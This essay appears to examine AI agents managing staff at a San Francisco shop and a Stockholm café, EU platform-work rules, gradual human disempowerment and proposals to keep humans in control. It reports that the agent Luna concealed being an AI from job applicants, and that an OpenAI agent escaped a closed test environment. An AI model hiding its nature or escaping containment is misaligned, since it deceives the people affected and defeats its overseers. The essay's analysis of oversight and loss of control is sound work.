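In 2026 an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, got some power over people's jobs. Andon Labs, an AI research company, gave it a lease on a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna offered some applicants work after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes.

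Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. Its reason was that disclosure would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". SFist (2026) reports that Luna hired its first two employees without telling them in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. An employer that conceals this denies applicants their easiest chance to refuse a machine's authority, which is before they accept the job.

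The employee dismissed in August had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under a handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But Luna had lost track of the handbook and kept forgiving the employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna still recommended a formal warning at first, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. It agreed to dismissal after a member of staff told it about earlier warnings and prompted it further.

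| Decision | What the agent did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Interviewed applicants and made offers | Watched, and became the legal employer |
| Rotas and stock | Decided, usually without approval | Helped when something broke |
| Dismissal | Recommended it after several prompts | Raised the matter, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |
| Anything illegal or unethical | Had no final say | Promised to step in |

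People raised the subject of dismissal, hinted at the answer and ended the employment, while the agent had been more lenient than they were. Andon Labs therefore gives the agent too much credit in calling this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a person. Gilman (2025), in Fortune, discusses human managers who ask AI whether to dismiss someone. A manager who asks a leading question can get the answer they wanted and then present it as the machine's.

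The company also replayed the scenario with other models. It says the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the same prompts, they don't show that any model would have raised the matter unasked. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson nevertheless warns that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to work for such models.

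So far Luna's staff have had more trouble with its incompetence than with its severity. It lost the rota the day after the shop opened and had to email every employee to ask who could come in. In June two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee behind the counter couldn't accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

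*The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) describes a similar experiment that Andon Labs runs at a café in Stockholm, where people make the coffee and an agent called Mona is in charge. In its first week of buying stock, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that displays Mona's stranger purchases to customers.

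The programmer Simon Willison objects to the burden on people who never agreed to take part. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) mentions suppliers who received emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever Mona tried to undo a mistake, and police who had to send back Mona's sketch of a street it had never seen. He argues that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. Unlike the suppliers, the baristas at least had an employer they could complain to.

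### Is this just the employer's power?

One view is that in all these cases employers are exercising their ordinary power through a tool. Somebody at Amazon chose the target rate, just as somebody once chose the speed of the conveyor belt. Employers can also be strict about lateness without an AI manager. Fortune (2026) reports that Target, Walmart and Amazon all have points-based attendance policies. In San Francisco, Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and without the company's prompting the late employee would probably still have a job. On this view, the old remedies are the right ones. Unions should bargain over the target, and courts should hold the employer liable and reject "the system decided" as a defence.

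The opposing view is that workers face a new kind of subjection because they have nobody to argue with. A supervisor who saw that an aisle was blocked can disregard a picker's low rate that day. The picker can remind him that she stayed late last week, or make him uncomfortable about punishing her. He may also want her goodwill the next time he is short of staff. None of this is possible with a scanner. A company can also set a new target in every warehouse in the country overnight, without any supervisor having to defend it to the workers.

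AI agents complicate this argument because people can argue with them. The baristas talked Mona out of its plan for the eggs, and in an earlier experiment Anthropic staff persuaded a shopkeeping agent to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. Some workers may find an AI manager easier to persuade than a human one. But a concession helps workers little if the agent lacks the authority to make it or forgets it by the next shift, as Luna forgot its own handbook.

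Human managers also have favourites and bad days, and some workers prefer a machine for that reason. In a 15-day experiment that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba received their lists of items to pick from either a machine or a person, both using the same rule to assign them. The workers thought the machine much fairer, and those who got their lists from it worked about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. Presumably they suspected the person of giving easier lists to friends. Their trust doesn't show that a machine is fair, since they might have trusted one with a biased rule just as much. The experiment also tested only how machines assign work, not how they dismiss people.

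Opinions of Luna differ too. The Israeli news site ynet, in *לראשונה* (2026), reports that other workers found working under an AI agent sickening. One of the shop's remaining employees told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", with a manager who was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop was losing money. He seems to have liked being left alone, which is different from liking a machine's consistency. A more capable agent would probably leave him alone less.

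The first view is right that the power belongs to the employer. If workers and courts treat the software as the boss, the people who set its targets escape responsibility. But the second view is right that workers lose something. The supervisor who gave the instruction used to hear the objection too, and sometimes had the power to act on it. An employer can automate the instruction and leave nobody to hear or act on objections. The picker is then more thoroughly subject to her employer than before, even if the target hasn't changed. The same scanner would be much less oppressive if a supervisor on the floor could cancel the warning.

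### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions about working conditions.

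MindLounge imagines a courier who opens her app one morning and reads that her account has been restricted for "violating platform rules". The message doesn't say which rules, and she has nobody to ask. The Directive would help her in several ways:

- **Information:** The platform must tell her in advance which automated systems monitor her or make decisions about her, and on what grounds it may restrict her account.
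- **A human decision:** A person, not software alone, must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close her account.
- **Reasons:** She must get written reasons by the day the restriction takes effect, and a contact person with whom she can discuss it.
- **Review:** She can ask the platform to review the decision, and it must reply within two weeks. If it has infringed her rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

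The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss them for doing so. Platforms also may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. The right to an explanation also covers decisions that software only supports, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that software makes alone. A platform therefore can't refuse to explain a decision because an employee clicked "approve".

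The Directive doesn't say how long that employee must spend on the case, so a platform could still have one person close hundreds of accounts a day. Courts may not accept this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated several drivers it accused of fraud.

The Directive also covers only platforms. People who pick items in an ordinary warehouse or work in a shop with an AI manager must rely on general employment and data protection law, though the software may manage their day just as closely.

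Twenty-three of the 27 member states missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by the day before, and Lithuania appears to be the fourth, since *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét szolgáló uniós előírásoknak* (Haász, 2026) lists it with the other three. The Czech Republic is only slightly late, as *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the expected start date for the main provisions of the country's draft law.

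In a country that is late to implement the Directive, a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company, so her protection depends on existing law. Unions fear that some governments will use the change to weaken that law as well. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) warned that careless drafting could leave workers with "empty rights on paper".

### Signs that a manager's authority is nominal

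A company can meet most of these requirements on paper by naming a manager who has no real control over the software. Workers and labour inspectors can look for several signs of this.

| Sign | What a worker may notice | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| The manager can't explain a decision | The answer only repeats the message on the screen | Whether the written reasons contain any fact that the software didn't supply |
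| The manager can't change it | Even an obvious mistake needs a request to another office | Whose login can reverse a decision, and whether past reversals lasted |
| The manager decides without hearing the worker | Nobody asked for her side before the warning arrived | How many seconds passed between recommendation and approval |
| The manager pays for disagreeing | Supervisors say that overriding the system will get them into trouble | Whether overrides count against the manager's own rating |
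| Work stops when the software does | Staff who know how to serve a customer aren't allowed to | What people were permitted to decide during the last breakdown |

One sign alone may have an innocent explanation. A company might send all requests for reversals to head office so that every branch treats lateness the same way, and that is acceptable if head office answers quickly and sometimes agrees.

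An inspector can learn more by asking the manager to cancel, on the spot, a recent warning that was plainly unfair, such as one for the 24 minutes behind the fallen pallet. If the manager can only forward the request to the team that runs the software, the inspector should speak to that team next, because it holds the authority that the manager has only in name.

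## When many separate delegations add up to a loss of human control

A labour inspector can usually trace a warehouse's software to a team that can change it, but there may be no such team when an outcome results from thousands of separate decisions to delegate. A bank lets software approve loans, a ministry lets it draft regulations, and a newspaper lets it choose the front page. Each has good reasons and can reverse its own decision, but nobody can reverse all the decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity, unlike a company, has no central authority or explicit objectives, so it can lose control as local delegations build up, many of them rational.

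### How influence could drain away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose the power to steer their societies without any revolt by the machines:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work, money and consent.
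2. AI may come to do most of that work better or more cheaply, including the thinking that earlier machines left to people.
3. Competition penalises any company or country that holds back.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and strikes and protests lose their force.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, even if every AI system did what its user asked.

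Every economy so far has needed people's work, so it is easy to overlook how much people's influence as customers depends on that need. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee to earn a living, and the buyer can pay for it because somebody needs the buyer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to paying for labour. If AI did most of the work, far less of the money would reach ordinary customers, and companies would have less reason to care what those customers wanted.

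The third step explains why sensible people might go along with this. Suppose ten insurers each pay an adjuster €30 to check each claim their software recommends refusing. One insurer drops the check and lowers its premiums. Customers can compare prices but not the quality of the checking, so they switch, and the other nine insurers drop the check too. Each insurer has acted reasonably, but customers of all ten have lost the person who might have spotted a wrongful refusal. A law requiring the check would protect careful insurers, unless foreign companies that skip it could sell in the same market.

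Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. People then become worse at the work before the machine is good at it, which strengthens the case for using the machine.

Hybrid decision-making doesn't necessarily prevent a loss of human control. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If one person with an AI agent wins the customers of a ten-person firm, and mostly passes on the agent's judgments, human influence has shrunk even though a person is still involved in every decision.

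### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human control in one area can spread to others. If so, the state might not protect people from a hostile economy, and public opinion might not restrain the state.

| | What ties it to people now | What AI could replace | How the loss could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, and customers with wages | Labour, and decisions about hiring and investment | AI-run companies spend their profits on lobbying and advertising |
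| Culture | Ideas survive only if people adopt them and pass them on | Writers, advisers and companions | People form their political views from what AI writes and selects |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Taxes on wages, administration, policing | Governments have less reason to protect people's incomes or free speech |

Repairing one loss of human influence can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen a basic income, so that people could still afford things like coffee. But citizens would lose influence over the state because it would get its money from a few companies instead of from them. The state would also gain influence over citizens, who would depend on it to live.

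The closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It also says that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries are better evidence that people can be fairly comfortable and still have little say in how they are governed. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a well-established democracy before it found any and remains one. Countries that secure people's rights before the government stops relying on their taxes may therefore be able to keep those rights.

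Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but no longer decide where their society is going, much like the slave of a kind master. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first outcome requires far fewer assumptions than the second and would be harder to notice.

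### Owners, voters and loyal machines

Machines have taken over human work for two centuries without people losing their influence. Labour's share of American output stayed at about 60 per cent for more than a hundred years. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI may outperform people at nearly all thinking work, which would leave them far fewer kinds of work to move to. That would be a break with the past, but it is still a forecast. If labour's share fell steadily for several years while output grew, past automation would be much less reassuring.

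People would also still own the companies and elect the governments. On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge about England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that existing wealth gives its owners little protection when new fortunes grow faster. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so it doesn't show that humanity as a whole could lose power. The example should worry someone whose savings are in a house more than a large shareholder in an AI company.

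Voters could keep their legal powers but no longer be able to use them effectively. A minister might ask an AI system which law to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means, and then sign the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, but also that depending on AI need not disempower them. The loss would be permanent only if people had no realistic way to regain their influence. A country could test this by asking whether its parliament could still pass and enforce a law that the AI companies opposed, using advice that didn't come from their systems.

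The most hopeful objection is that AI could represent people's interests faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. All ten insurers' agents could be loyal, for example, and each would still recommend dropping the check because that serves its insurer. Customers' own agents could counter this by comparing how insurers treat claims and bargaining for thousands of customers at once, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such AI delegates. Loyal AI is therefore part of the solution, provided that ordinary people's agents are about as capable as the companies' and can reach agreements that bind everyone.

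### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline describe how each loss leads to further losses but leave out human reactions that could slow or reverse the process. People who lose their work may organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. A uniform worldwide decline is also unlikely, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control of the economy. Jedlička thinks the greatest upheaval might come before the most advanced AI does, because people act on what they expect.

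This criticism is fair because Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict beyond suggesting that AI-run policing could suppress it. But history is better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The machine-breakers lost, though Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they struck for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers will have less of that leverage as AI improves, so they would do well to use it early. Jedlička's historical comparisons make decline look less inevitable, but we can't tell from them how likely it is.

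### Who is in charge at an AI company?

People have delegated more to AI in AI development than in almost any other field. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

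Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that AI was not developing Google's models alone. The people involved in those changes had some chance to notice a mistake or change direction.

The figure doesn't show how much they decided. "Steering" could mean designing a change in detail or typing one sentence. The figure also counts every change equally, although the remaining 12 per cent could be spelling corrections or could alter the goals a model learns.

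The percentage of changes that people contribute to can even stay the same while their influence falls. Suppose 100 engineers each work 40 hours a week and contribute to 880 of that week's 1,000 changes. They have about four and a half hours for each. If AI raises the number of changes to 8,000 a week and the engineers still contribute to 88 per cent, they have about 34 minutes for each.

To find out who is in charge, an auditor would ask who sets the goals, how often people reject the AI's work, and whether the company could switch its agents off for a week. A company that could do so is not subordinate to the AI that writes its code, but it may be unwilling to keep its agents off for long while its rivals carry on. In September, an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real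 competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Figures like DeepMind's may also go out of date quickly. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible because the article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists build its successors. Others use the term only for AI that builds its successors alone, which Anthropic says has not happened yet.

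### When human advantages run out

Many hybrid arrangements give people a role because people do some part of the job better than the machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that where AI has overtaken experts on well-defined tasks, it has often gone from well below their level to matching or beating it in one to two years. In late 2023, for example, experts scored 65 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and the best AI model scored 39 per cent. About a year later, leading models had passed the experts.

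Margondai and colleagues list several advantages that people still had, including reliability on long projects, handling new kinds of problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples and physical work. The advantage on long projects is shrinking fast. The research group METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured mostly on software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. Suppose a company reserves jobs of more than eight hours for its staff because agents fail at half of them. A year later, agents would fail that often only on jobs of about 80 hours. If the company reviewed its rule once a year, the rule would be outdated for most of that time.

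When people lose their advantage at a task, the organisation has to hand it over or find another reason to keep them involved. Margondai and colleagues want to move people towards specifying tasks, checking results and overseeing the machine. But people can lose their advantage at checking too. Anthropic's automated check already caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Choosing goals and hearing appeals are safer roles to reserve for people than "the difficult cases", which may become fewer every year.

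Control could also slip away quickly. If thousands of organisations lose the same human advantage within a year or two, each may remove people for good reasons before any government notices how many have done so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. A government could start by asking large companies to report which decisions they have delegated and how long each delegation would take to reverse.

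### Two proposals to hold a line

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. Each would require something definite in practice:

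| Aim | What it would require |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Tests with planted failures, and someone with the authority to stop the system |
| Governments and the public know the risks | A duty to report incidents, with a deadline and penalties |
| Independent experts check developers | Access to models before release, including those that companies use only internally |
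| AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Agreement on which uses are harmful, and security against theft |

The first aim is the hardest to meet. Faisal reports that the day before Burnham spoke, the government's AI Security Institute warned in a letter that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". The United States and China would also have to agree, and the talks on autonomous weapons have shown how easily a few states can block binding rules. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

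Even if the Compact fully succeeded, it might not prevent gradual disempowerment. Every AI system could have a working off-switch, but society could depend on the systems too much to turn them off. The Compact would need to cover that dependence too, for instance by requiring hospitals, banks and ministries to show that they can work without AI for a time.

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The proposal doesn't rely on alignment to keep people in charge. The two executives argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human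 control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

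A perplexity score doesn't directly compare a model's abilities with people's. Models already predict text better than people do, so negotiators would have to decide which score corresponds to a dangerous lead over people in science, persuasion or planning. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argues in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies would at least need a shared secret test and an inspector who could run it on unreleased models.

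OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, but a company isn't really bound by a limit it can raise whenever it is satisfied with its own safeguards, so someone else has to be able to refuse the increase.

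One company acting alone can do little. Also on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

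Kulveit and colleagues would expect any such limit to come under pressure. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may lose power to one that doesn't. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps and say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Should people stay in control for ever?

Some people think humans can't stay in control of machines, or shouldn't. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and expected people to eventually give way to them. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that the transfer of power to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also thinks people could not control superintelligence,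 but concludes that they shouldn't build it.

The case against permanent human control is stronger if machines come to have interests. People would then be masters, even if kind ones, of beings that might be wiser than they are. But that is a reason to share power with machines on fair terms, which would include protecting people from domination too. The comparison between machines and children is weaker than it sounds, because children need much the same food, air and affection as their parents, and machines may need none of these. A transfer of power to machines would not be desirable just because it was inevitable, and it might be avoidable if enough people refused to build them.

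There are also options between full human control and none. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect advanced AI to emerge from large networks of agents and people, and want people to learn how to govern these networks. No person could approve every action in such a network, but people might control it much as citizens control a state, through general rules, courts and the power to replace whoever is in charge.

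People probably don't need to decide now whether humans should keep control for ever. They can still choose to share control later, once they know whether machines have interests and how machines use power, but they may not be able to get it back if they give it up too early.
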